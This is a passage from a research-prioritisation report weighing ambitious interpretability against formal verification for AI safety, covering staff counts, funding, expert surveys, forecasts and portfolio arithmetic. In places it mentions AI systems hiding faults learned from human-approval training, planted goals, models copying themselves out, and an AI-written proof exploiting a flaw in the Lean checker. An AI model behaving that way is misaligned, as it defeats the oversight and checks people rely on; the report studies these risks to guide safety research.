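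The calculation changes if work now makes later AI labour more useful. Suppose that a year before the deadline, AI can do the work of 1,000 researchers, but people need six months to decide what it should do and how to score the results. AI would then do 500 researcher-years of useful work. If ten people could cut the delay to three months by preparing for two years, it would do 750. Their 20 researcher-years of preparation would add 250 researcher-years of useful AI work.

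Some of the preparation also has to happen in order. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that most claims about a model's safety will depend on a stack of earlier assumptions. For example, researchers need to know whether a model recognises tests before they can rely on its test results. More agents don't help much when each step has to wait for the one before. The essay recommends starting to automate safety work now, which would also show where the agents fail.

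In Anthropic's study, giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference to their results, so preparing a long list of research ideas may not be much use. Good benchmarks were essential. For ambitious interpretability, the equivalent would be tests of understanding that stay reliable when agents search for ways to pass them, and networks whose workings researchers already know. For formal verification, it would be specifications, world models and tools that let people see what a proof assumes.

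The work also needs people who can judge the results. Reviewers who have never explained a circuit by hand may not notice that an agent's test left out a backup mechanism, and they can't gain that experience in the few months before a deadline. This is a reason for some people to keep doing work by hand that AI will soon do faster. A few dozen skilled reviewers might be enough to direct a great deal of AI labour, though, so it doesn't justify having many people do it.

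How long people can wait depends on when AI can do the work. The researcher David Demitri Africa estimates that if recent trends continue, agents could handle open-ended experiments lasting about a week by mid-2027, but not a full research project. On that schedule, it makes sense to leave long proofs and routine experiments to AI. Delaying the development of tests and specifications is much riskier, because without them, agents would have no reliable way to tell good work from bad.

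## How neglected are the two strategies?

Estimates of how many people work on each strategy are rough and depend heavily on who counts. Both fields may have fewer than a few dozen skilled reviewers to spare.

### Who works on what

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by one researcher, lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff at each. It bases these estimates on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and describes them as intuitive guesses. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is instead organised by research agenda and covers the year to the end of November 2025. The reviewers weren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry, but they asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew.

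| Work counted (all 2025) | People | Papers and posts listed | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical AI safety research | 604 | – | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Misses many academics and company staff |
| Ten interpretability organisations | 122 | – | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Includes all 40 people counted at Anthropic, but nobody at OpenAI or Google DeepMind |
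| "Provably safe AI" | 1 | – | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Leaves out the teams that ARIA funds |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Includes people who study single behaviours |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 50–100 | 44 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Overlaps with reverse engineering |
| Testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm | 10–30 | 3 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Overlaps with reverse engineering |
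| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Hard to separate from other entries |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | 5 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | The top of the range is ten times the bottom |
| Improving models by further training | over 500 | – | Arb Research | Includes companies' ordinary training staff |

Adding up the ranges in the *Shallow review* would count some people more than once, because the same person can appear in several entries. Leo Gao is in at least three. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same range of 30–60 people. The lists of papers also contain mistakes. One organisation complained that the review had given its three papers nonexistent titles, apparently made up by a language model, and the reviewers corrected the entry.

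The figure in the first row is probably too low. It includes only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, and one commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that the researcher had repeatedly raised his figures for past years, and suggested the true total might be 50–100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200 people. Both sources put growth at about 20% a year, so the 2026 figure should be higher still. A single new organisation can also change the total. Resolution, founded in 2026 with $160 million to work on understanding advanced AI and on looser forms of guarantee, plans to employ 40 to 80 people.

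For comparison, the companies that develop the most advanced models had more than 17,000 staff between them in 2025. Both strategies are neglected by that standard, but nearly everything else in AI safety is too, so the comparison doesn't help anyone choose between safety agendas.

### Where the money comes from

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names funders but doesn't add up what they give. For work on sparse autoencoders, it lists the funders as "everyone, roughly", including the large AI companies and Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Some of the money for interpretability is commercial. Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools, had an estimated 29 staff, more than any other interpretability organisation except Anthropic. Guaranteed safe AI relies more on public and philanthropic money, from ARIA, Coefficient Giving,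 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a few others.

A rough calculation suggests that the two strategies are closer in funding than in staff. ARIA's £59 million over three and a half years is about £17 million a year, or roughly $22 million. If a researcher costs $150 an hour, the figure Chen and colleagues used, a full-time post costs about $300,000 a year. The 100 to 200 people in reverse engineering would cost $30–60 million a year, excluding computing. So one British programme may have between a third and three quarters as much money as all of reverse engineering.

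Some of the most ambitious work receives very little funding. One estimate puts the Alignment Research Center at six to ten researchers and a budget of about $500,000 a year. The budget figure is probably an underestimate, since it comes to at most about $80,000 per researcher, but even a budget several times larger would be small compared with ARIA's programme.

### A crowded label

Segerie complained in 2023 that too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability. One commenter strongly disagreed with his essay and called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but accepted that, judging by Segerie's figures for junior researchers' projects, people were probably giving it too much weight. Interpretability organisations had about a fifth of the people counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which is consistent with that view.

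But most of these people aren't trying to explain a whole network. Judging by their titles, many of the 33 papers and posts under reverse engineering study one ability, such as adding numbers, filtering a list or keeping track of what a character in a story believes. Only a handful are about splitting a network's weights into separate parts, which is closer to a complete explanation. The list omits the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues published that year, so it isn't a reliable guide to ambitious work either.

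Suppose 150 people work on reverse engineering, of whom 20 want a complete explanation. If all 150 count, one more person adds 0.7% to the total. If only the 20 count, one more adds 5%, which makes the work look more than seven times as neglected. But the other 130 also develop tools and discover things that the 20 can use. If each of them contributes a fifth as much to the ambitious goal as one of the 20 does, the total is equivalent to 46 people pursuing that goal, and one more adds about 2%. The work is then about three times as neglected as it looks when all 150 count equally.

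Nanda's team has also moved away from complete reverse-engineering, but this makes the work only slightly more neglected. If 15 of the 150 people left, each newcomer's share of the total would rise by about 11%, and half the field would have to leave to double it. If the team's reasons for leaving also lower the chance of success by more than a tenth, joining is a worse choice than before, even though the field is less crowded.

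Some routes to full understanding may be more neglected than interpretability. Another commenter on Segerie's essay suggested working directly on mathematical theories of deep learning and using interpretability to find where they fail. The commenter gave the example of the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks as if their neurons kept responding to the same things throughout training. Someone could use it to work out which tasks should be easy for language models, but according to the commenter nobody had bothered to try.

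Others replied that the theory couldn't account for some of the most interesting discoveries. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello learns to represent the board internally. A random starting network would hardly ever contain neurons that represent the board, and the theory assumes that training doesn't create them. This objection may be one reason few people in AI safety use the theory, and it suggests the route is less promising than its neglect makes it look.

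### One person or fifty

The count for formal verification depends even more on definitions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists one person under "provably safe AI", who works at ARIA. Another estimate for 2025 puts about 50 full-time mathematicians and software engineers on ARIA's programme. ARIA mostly pays outside teams, so the count is close to one if it includes only ARIA's own staff and close to 50 if it includes everyone ARIA pays. The second figure is more useful for judging neglectedness, though it may have fallen since ARIA changed its plans.

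Neither figure includes the wider field of formal methods. Researchers entered thirteen tools in the 2026 competition for verifying neural networks, and many others build proof assistants or verify ordinary software. Arb Research's method would miss most of them, because its reviewers searched one large archive for papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and added work by about 120 known safety researchers and posts from specialist forums. A paper on proving that an aircraft controller is stable might use none of those search terms.

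Arb Research also leaves out security, where ARIA now concentrates its work. A later edition with the same rules could therefore report fewer people in guaranteed safe AI even if the same people were still writing proofs.

Software verification is an established field that AI safety researchers can draw on, but very few people seem to be trying to specify and prove limits on an AI system's own behavior. Of the five items that the *Shallow review* lists under guaranteed safe AI, two are about using AI to write verified programs, one is a workshop report and one is an essay on formal methods. Only the fifth, a benchmark called SafePlanBench, clearly tests the approach on AI agents.

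### Will companies do it anyway?

If companies will pay for verified software, an extra altruistic researcher or donation may make little difference. ARIA reasoned this way about proof-writing AI when it dropped its plan for a specialist team. Companies also have a direct interest in verifying products whose failure would cost them a lot, such as computer chips and aircraft controls.

But demand for proofs has fallen short of expectations before. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, wrote in 1995 that researchers ten years earlier had expected programmers to welcome their help as software became larger and more critical. Software did grow, but programmers mostly managed without proofs. Hoare found that most failures came from misunderstanding what the software needed to do, or from bad management. He concluded that the world didn't suffer much from the problem his research was meant to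 solve. Hostile hackers have since made software faults more damaging, and AI has made proofs easier to produce, so demand may be stronger now. His point about requirements still applies, because proving that software meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes what the customer needs.

Companies are least likely to pay for such work when other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose proving a limit on an AI agent's actions would cost $10 million and reduce expected losses by $2 million for the company and $100 million for everyone else. The total benefit would far exceed the cost, but the company will refuse to pay unless customers, insurers or the law make it responsible for the wider losses.

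One user of proof assistants, who considered formal verification as a career in 2021, thought that regulation would largely decide how much altruists could add. People who wanted money or status would do the work if the law firmly required proofs, while developers could ignore even an excellent method if it required nothing. Altruists would be most useful helping to write the rules, or building tools that the market had failed to provide where the rules were weak. The same writer saw a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that improving verification tools was not a good way to reduce existential risk from AI.

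This supports leaving general proof tools to companies, except where a missing tool is holding up work that companies won't pay for. But it doesn't support letting companies decide what harm an AI system must never cause, because a company writing that specification would have an incentive to choose one its product already met.

Companies will also pay for some interpretability because they want to know why their models misbehave. But they can often stop once they have fixed the fault, just as Anthropic could repair a safety test without explaining the rest of the model. Complete explanations are therefore more likely to need outside funding, unless partial methods start to fail in ways that lose companies customers.

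### Have experts already rejected it?

A field may also be small because people who understand it think it is hopeless. This should worry a newcomer more if experts have examined the idea closely.

Suppose a researcher thinks a strategy has a 50% chance of being workable, then learns that few people work on it. If experts have looked at it carefully, perhaps 80% of unworkable strategies would have few researchers, compared with 30% of workable ones. The chance that this one is workable then falls to about 27%. If experts have hardly looked, perhaps 70% of workable strategies would also have few researchers, and the chance falls only to about 47%.

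Neither fall is large enough to cancel the advantage of a small field. If the field has a tenth as many people as an otherwise similar one, each newcomer adds a share of the total ten times as large. Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, even if the chance of success fell from 50% to 27%, an additional person would still do more than five times as much good in the smaller field. Scarcity would have to lower the chance of success tenfold to cancel the advantage. That could happen if experts had good evidence that the strategy was impossible, but that evidence would then matter far more than the number of people.

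Few people combine formal methods with AI safety, though not necessarily because the work is hopeless. The two fields have separate research cultures, and one commenter who had worked in both thought most altruists skilled at formal verification would do more good working directly on alignment. That is advice about how to spend one's time, and it doesn't imply that verification can't work. But some people who know formal methods well, such as Hatfield-Dodds, still reject guaranteed safe AI. His objections to world models deserve more weight than the small number of people working in the area.

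Experts can also be wrong about a whole field. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author of the original proposal blames an earlier generation's dismissal of formal verification for 45 years of "disastrous consequences". Researchers have since verified a kernel and a compiler, so anyone who thought such proofs were hopeless was wrong. This is weak evidence against today's critics, because most of them accept proofs about software but doubt that anyone can specify harm or model the open world.

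Experienced people tried ambitious interpretability and left, which is better evidence against it than a lack of newcomers. But Nanda's team published its reasons, and several concern better opportunities elsewhere. Someone who has already lowered their estimate because of the team's technical arguments shouldn't lower it again because the team acted on them.

### Does a field need a minimum number of people?

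The first researchers in a neglected field may achieve little if the work needs a minimum number of people. The seL4 proof and its tools took about 25 person-years. A project of that size with a deadline five years away would need five people, because four could do only 20 person-years of work in that time. A sixth would add little except insurance against delays. The fourth person to join is useful only if a fifth is likely to follow, so a funder who can hire all five at once is in a better position than a researcher deciding alone.

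That example exaggerates the problem, because an unfinished project can leave behind tools for others to use, as seL4 did. AI has probably also reduced the minimum effort needed to write proofs. Paraskevopoulou guided a coding assistant through a proof that would once have taken experts months. The minimum may be higher for specifications, since engineers, regulators and the people who run a system all have to contribute, and AI can't decide for them which risks to accept.

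There is less reason to think that interpretability needs a minimum number of people to make progress. Small teams have regularly produced useful results, and they share tools and models with a much larger community. Ruling out deception may require a minimum level of understanding, but nobody knows how many people it would take to reach that level, so the expected return from adding each person still falls as the field grows.

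*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggests that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. It compares AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and with Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, which had about 2,000. The figures come from ChatGPT with a web search, so they are approximate. One commenter replied that having too few people on AI safety would be much worse than having too many.

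If the comparison is right, technical AI safety as a whole was still several times too small in 2025, and the next few hundred people could be as valuable as the first few hundred. But biologists knew roughly what sequencing a genome would involve and could divide the work among about 20 centres, whereas nobody yet knows how to divide up the work of explaining a large neural network. The same list includes the ITER fusion experiment, which began in 2006 and has about 5,000 staff, and fusion power still isn't commercially viable.

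## What do specialists expect, and how have earlier predictions fared?

Most judgements about whether these strategies are tractable come from people arguing for or against them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected opinions more systematically for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A few people have also made predictions with dates, or bet money on them, which gives some idea of how reliable such judgements are.

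### What 53 specialists thought

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

The specialists rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average ratings, so the maximum is 25, and an area with a neutral average of 3 on both would score 9.

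At least three people rated 76 of the areas on both scales. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with a promise of 21.25. These are the results for areas close to the two strategies, with one popular rival for comparison:

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
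| Mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | 12 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | 13 |
| Changing early training to make models easier to interpret | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 15.20 | 27 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but may not say) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures, including guaranteed safe AI | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 | 45 |
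| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 | 54 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |

The specialists rated feature and circuit analysis, the usual way to understand an existing model, much lower than validating and applying interpretability methods. This seems to support the pragmatists, though Gao also wants better ways to validate explanations. The specialists were fairly optimistic about changing how developers train models, the approach Gao's team later took with weight-sparse models.

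Too few people rated the areas for the exact ranks to mean much. If one of the three people who rated the importance of work on models' reasoning had given it 4 instead of 5, that area would have fallen from 12th to 18th. People also chose which areas to rate, so some may have favoured their own work.

Specialists also disagreed strongly with each other, most of all about verifiable architectures. The published average and variance imply that, of the twelve who rated that area's tractability, five strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. The average of 3.33 hides this split and suggests mild optimism. Feature and circuit analysis had the second most disagreement, and none of its seven raters was neutral about its importance.

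### What $10 million over two years leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues classify eight areas as highly important but not tractable on this budget. Six concern security, such as controlling access to models, protecting their weights and stopping them from copying themselves elsewhere. The other two are the mechanisms of models' reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge, which both require a deep understanding of models. Formal verification isn't among the eight because its average importance rating was below 4.

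"Not tractable" is too strong a description of some of these areas. The work on reasoning scored 3.5 for tractability, above neutral, and is among the survey's 15 most promising areas.

At $300,000 a year for each researcher, $10 million would pay about 17 people for two years, before any computing costs. That is about 33 person-years, roughly a third more than it took to design, write and verify seL4. A programme that needed ten years of steady work could score badly even if it was very likely to succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to help people decide where to put modest sums soon, not to assess grand challenges.

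The importance scale has a similar limit. A method that could prevent human extinction gets the same score as one that prevents an accident with 101 deaths if people strongly agree that each would significantly reduce severe harm. Much of the case for the two strategies is that they could help prevent the worst outcomes, so the scale probably puts them at a disadvantage.

Asking about a fixed sum also mixes tractability with neglectedness. Seventeen more people would increase the 100 to 200 in reverse engineering by 8–17%, but they would more than quadruple a field of five. Specialists who took this into account would have given the smaller field a higher score even if its problems were no easier. Anyone who multiplied "promise" by a separate score for neglectedness would count neglectedness twice.

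### Predictions about proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that building provably safe AI would "soon be technically feasible", using AI for both formal verification and mechanistic interpretability. "Soon" is too vague to check. Omohundro was more specific in August 2024, when he reported that several experts expected systems based on language models to reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026.

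This prediction was right for mathematics and may even have been too cautious. By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving new research-level theorems. Kan and colleagues found that these systems could also prove lemmas about software that take experts hours or days.

Omohundro expected this ability to "open the floodgates" for safety applications, which is harder to confirm. *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg on why success in mathematics doesn't carry over directly to verifying software. Ehrenborg's *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* describes a test in which an AI system must write both a program and its proof from a specification alone. Success rates were 82% in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs), and 27% in Lean.

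Ehrenborg and his colleagues also collected specifications from a commercially used cryptography library, where an expert may need days to verify one function. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs. Kan and colleagues' results in July came from a much stronger model, so the low score may reflect the limits of GPT-5-mini more than the limits of AI.

Automatic verification has progressed quickly. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that its success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, and his team was trying to produce a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Even Dalrymple, who had planned a programme around such progress, underestimated how quickly general models would improve. But verifying a messaging app is ordinary software security, and nobody has yet used automatic verification to provide the guarantees about powerful AI that Tegmark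 and Omohundro had in mind.

### Predictions about interpretability

In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Missing the 2027 goal, which people sometimes treat as a forecast, would not make his actual forecast wrong.

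When Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

As of October 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it has reached the target of detecting "most" of a model's problems. Its Jacobian lens did detect a planted goal, but Nanda doesn't expect the lens to flag everything important. Detecting most problems is easier than detecting everything important, but it is harder to check, because nobody has the complete list of a model's problems needed to calculate the share detected.

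By July 2025, Nanda's own view of the field had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", as he said in his interview with Wiblin. The two can be equally valuable, because a large enough benefit makes up for a low chance of getting it. So this change shows that a leading researcher came to think full reverse-engineering was less likely, but it doesn't by itself show that he thought interpretability was less worthwhile.

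Others remain optimistic. Eric Ho, the founder of Goodfire, predicted in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028. He called himself "very biased", and his company sells interpretability tools. *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes* gives one research direction a 40% chance of solving interpretability.

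An earlier sceptical assessment has held up better so far. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, written after the first results from learned dictionaries, argued that the field was far from ambitious success because its explanations accounted for so little of models' performance. It still considered the field a reasonable bet for some resources, since it is hard to be confident that a new field won't work.

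### Prediction markets

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are less informative here than they might seem. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was a play-money market on a list of problems Nanda proposed in December 2022. When the market opened in July 2023, the list recorded work on 12 of the 200 problems. The market resolved at 14%, or 28 problems.

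Despite the title, a problem counted if the list recorded any work on it, even if no one had solved it, so the result may overstate how many problems people solved. It may also understate how much work they did, because it depended on someone keeping the list up to date.

Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026, with very few traders. A Manifold user pointed out that the market pays out only once there is a consensus that researchers understand the whole model, and otherwise stays open indefinitely. The price is therefore closer to the chance that this will ever happen than to the share of GPT-2 that researchers understood, but someone who bets against it may never be paid.

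A prediction market due to close at the end of 2026 is about whether anyone has found a kind of pattern inside a language model that AI and cognitive science researchers didn't know about in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, will judge the outcome. According to the Manifold page, he was responding partly to an experiment in which researchers edited a model to "believe" that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. He thought AI pioneers could already have represented such a simple fact in their programs.

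Later work made the Eiffel Tower experiment look less impressive for another reason. Nanda told Wiblin that the edit seems to add a very strong new association with Rome without removing the old one with Paris. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may output "Rome". Judgements about tractability were therefore too optimistic if they relied on researchers cleanly replacing a fact. Anthropic's 2026 discovery of a "global workspace" may not meet Yudkowsky's test either, because cognitive scientists were using that idea well before 2006.

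In September 2025, another market, Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via mechanistic interpretability*, which had 16 traders, gave a 64% chance that the figure for 2028 would be at least $10 million. A company could easily earn that much from partial understanding, so a correct forecast would be little evidence about full understanding.

### Two wagers on verification

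*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that the lock project would fail, and someone who had co-written the original guaranteed safe AI proposal accepted. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he was arguing that people should do these projects, not predicting that they would.

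Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a verified design that rules out mechanical picking and built at least three locks to match it. His opponent wins if those locks exist and credible attempts by experts to pick one have failed by the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds is risking $10,000 and his opponent $1,000. Ignoring draws, Hatfield-Dodds needs to be at least 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth making, while his opponent needs only a 9% chance.

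A lock is a good test because it is simple but physical. One observer asked what would count as picking it, and another replied that defining this well was a large part of the challenge. However, Hatfield-Dodds could win because nobody tried to build one, which wouldn't show that building one was impossible.

The other wager is about whether people can trust the proof checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between its two authors on whether an AI-written proof will turn out to exploit a flaw in Lean. They agree that this would be a serious case of misalignment and would show that Lean needs strengthening. Lean's developers didn't originally design it to keep out malicious agents.

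### How reliable are these judgements?

Too few predictions have reached their deadlines to calculate an error rate, and people who publish predictions tend to have strong views. Still, forecasts about proof-writing have done better than hopes of fully understanding models. One likely reason is that a checker accepts or rejects each proof, so forecasters can follow a success rate over time. Interpretability has no comparable measure, and even a prediction market with a numerical result was resolved by counting attempts as solutions.

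Omohundro's experts were right about theorem proving, but that didn't show how soon anyone would write adequate specifications or get companies to use them. Judgements of tractability are probably most reliable for narrow tasks where progress has been measured over time, and much less reliable for the work that has to follow.

The survey's score for formal verification is already out of date for the same reason. Specialists might now rate the technical problem as easier, because AI can do much more of the proving. But they might also think an extra $10 million would now achieve less, if it paid for proof-writing that general models will soon do anyway.

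## How should these judgements shape research priorities?

Estimates of whether the two strategies can succeed are very uncertain, but funders and researchers have to choose what to work on anyway. A simple calculation shows which uncertainties matter most.

### Two invented options

Option A is a hard strategy and option B is a more modest programme. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of success | Value of success | Researchers | Value of the next researcher |
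|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5% | 10 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Option B | 60% | 1 | 500 | 0.0012 |

If returns are roughly logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt expects for problems of unknown difficulty, the value of the next researcher is

chance of success × value of success ÷ number of researchers

"Chance" here means the chance that a field succeeds if its total effort grows by the same fixed factor for both options. Although A will probably fail, one more researcher does about eight times as much good working on A as on B.

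A falls behind B if its chance of success is below 0.6%, because 0.6% × 10 ÷ 50 is also 0.0012. A deadline raises that threshold. If a successful A would have only a 20% chance of arriving in time, and B's 60% already allows for the deadline, A needs at least a 3% chance of working to match B.

Without the deadline, a critic who prefers B has to believe that A is at least 100 times less tractable, since 60% is 100 times 0.6%. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that this is a very strong claim. It would require that B is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for A. Critics of the two strategies often make the last claim, for example when they say that nobody can write an adequate world model for the open world. They need to defend that claim, because ordinary pessimism about a difficult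 problem isn't enough to put B ahead.

### If nothing works below 500 people

Now suppose neither option can achieve anything with fewer than 500 people. B already has enough. The 51st researcher on A would achieve nothing unless 449 others followed, so someone choosing alone should join B.

For a funder who can hire 450 people at once, A is ahead again, provided its chance of success with 500 people is above 3.9%. If that chance is 5%, hiring them for A is worth 5% × 10 = 0.5. Hiring them for B would nearly double its staff, which under logarithmic returns is worth 0.6 × ln(950 ÷ 500), or about 0.39. At $300,000 each, 450 people would cost $135 million a year, which few funders could pay.

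The Global Priorities Project describes a mixed case, in which a task of unknown difficulty also requires a lot of routine work. Success may be quite likely soon after the routine work is finished, so the people who take a field just past that point could be more valuable than those who join much earlier or much later.

### Funding a portfolio

Without a minimum, a funder in charge of all 550 researchers shouldn't move everyone to A, because each researcher added to A contributes less than the one before. The best split is proportional to chance × value, which is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so 250 people should work on A and 300 on B. At that point, another researcher would add 0.002 to either. Even a funder who cares only about the expected result should therefore fund both.

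Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues for an "anytime" portfolio, which would provide the best feasible safety techniques at each stage of AI development. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a range of research meant to cover optimistic scenarios, where current techniques are enough to align AI, intermediate ones, where substantial further work is needed, and pessimistic ones, where alignment is impossible. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would mainly aim to recognise the situation and find evidence that would persuade everyone else. It sees mechanistic interpretability as a high-risk bet that helps to cover this case. By that reasoning, interpretability could be worth funding even if it never made a model safe, as long as it could show that a model was dangerous.

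A new approach adds most to a research portfolio if it works where the others fail. Suppose easier methods would prevent a catastrophe in 60% of cases, and a hard strategy would prevent it in 5%. The hard strategy adds five percentage points if it works only where the easier methods fail, two points if the two succeed independently, and nothing if it works only where the easier methods also work.

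Nearly everyone in this debate accepts some kind of research portfolio. Nanda's team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". The commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who thinks full understanding is unattainable still wants the portfolio to include most of the ambitious research agendas, because they seem especially likely to give people new abilities and many of them may carry over to very different AI systems. The disagreement is about how large each share should be.

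### Working on the cases where alignment is hard

Some researchers would give the hard strategies a large share because they may help in the most dangerous cases. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that humanity probably survives anyway if AI can be aligned by the usual engineering method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. It concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where this method isn't enough.

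The essay describes several ways the usual method can fail. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while customers have as many problems as before. Training an AI system on human approval could similarly teach it to hide its faults. In another example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, but nobody asks whether it can easily be turned into a bomb.

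Interpretability could make hidden faults visible, so that developers could go back to finding and fixing them. Formal verification would do less for the owner of the fusion generator. A proof that the generator produces the promised power would be correct but wouldn't cover bombs, and someone would have to think of bombs before trying to prove anything about them.

The argument also leaves out how much anyone can achieve in the hard cases. Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team credits with reaching many of its views before it did, expects success to follow a logistic curve:

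chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *x* stands for how favourable the situation is, including the safety work people have done. An increase of 0.1 in *x* raises the chance of success by about 2.5 percentage points if that chance starts at 50%, by 0.5 points if it starts at 95%, and by 0.1 points if it starts at 1%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy (95% success), a 30% chance that it is moderately hard (50% success) and a 20% chance that it is extremely hard (1% success). About three quarters of the expected benefit of increasing *x* then comes from the moderately hard case.

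This calculation assumes that a piece of work increases *x* by the same amount in every case. Methods that take little effort might achieve nothing against a system that hides its faults well, while fully understanding the system might help a great deal. The hard cases deserve priority if someone has a method that would make a large difference there, but their importance isn't evidence that such a method exists.

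A strategy can also be hard to carry out and still be of little use in the hardest cases. Nate Soares expects AI systems to become much more capable quite suddenly, at which point earlier methods of aligning them will stop working. In 2022 he strongly supported more work on interpretability, but thought it would solve this problem only if the tools kept working on the system's more difficult concepts after the change, the system was unusually easy to direct towards a chosen goal, and researchers understood it well enough to do so. He was sceptical of all three, and thought the field was pursuing much less ambitious goals.

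Ammann intends guaranteed safe AI for systems that are too dangerous to use directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone, and doesn't claim that it would work in the hardest cases either. It is therefore a strategy for cases of medium difficulty, where Shah's curve suggests that work matters most.

### Asking for results on proxy tasks

Nanda's team would judge all these approaches by results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a proxy task is good only if success on it would make researchers believe they had made progress towards the real goal. Researchers may also explore without a task, but only for a period they fix in advance, and the team aims for two weeks. If researchers haven't found a task that validates their idea by then, they can extend the time once, by a fixed period. If they still can't find one, the team advises them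 to stop.

This rule helps more the sooner good ideas show promise. Suppose 5% of ideas are good and a researcher has 50 weeks. She could try 25 ideas for two weeks each, or two ideas for 25 weeks each, which is always long enough to recognise a good one. If half of the good ideas show promise within two weeks, she would find 0.63 good ideas on average with the short trials and 0.1 with the long ones. The long trials do better only if fewer than 8% of good ideas show promise that early. That could be true of a new way to train networks, and the team agrees that research on new architectures needs longer trials.

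The rule allows research aimed at understanding. A proxy task can be to predict what will happen when someone changes a prompt or alters a network, so the correct prediction about long lists in Gao's sparse models would presumably count. But the team wants projects on small or artificial models to meet a higher standard, because it thinks the quirks of these models may not carry over to the most capable systems, which makes them poor places for open-ended exploration. Most of the ambitious work currently uses such models, so the higher standard affects it more than the time limit does.

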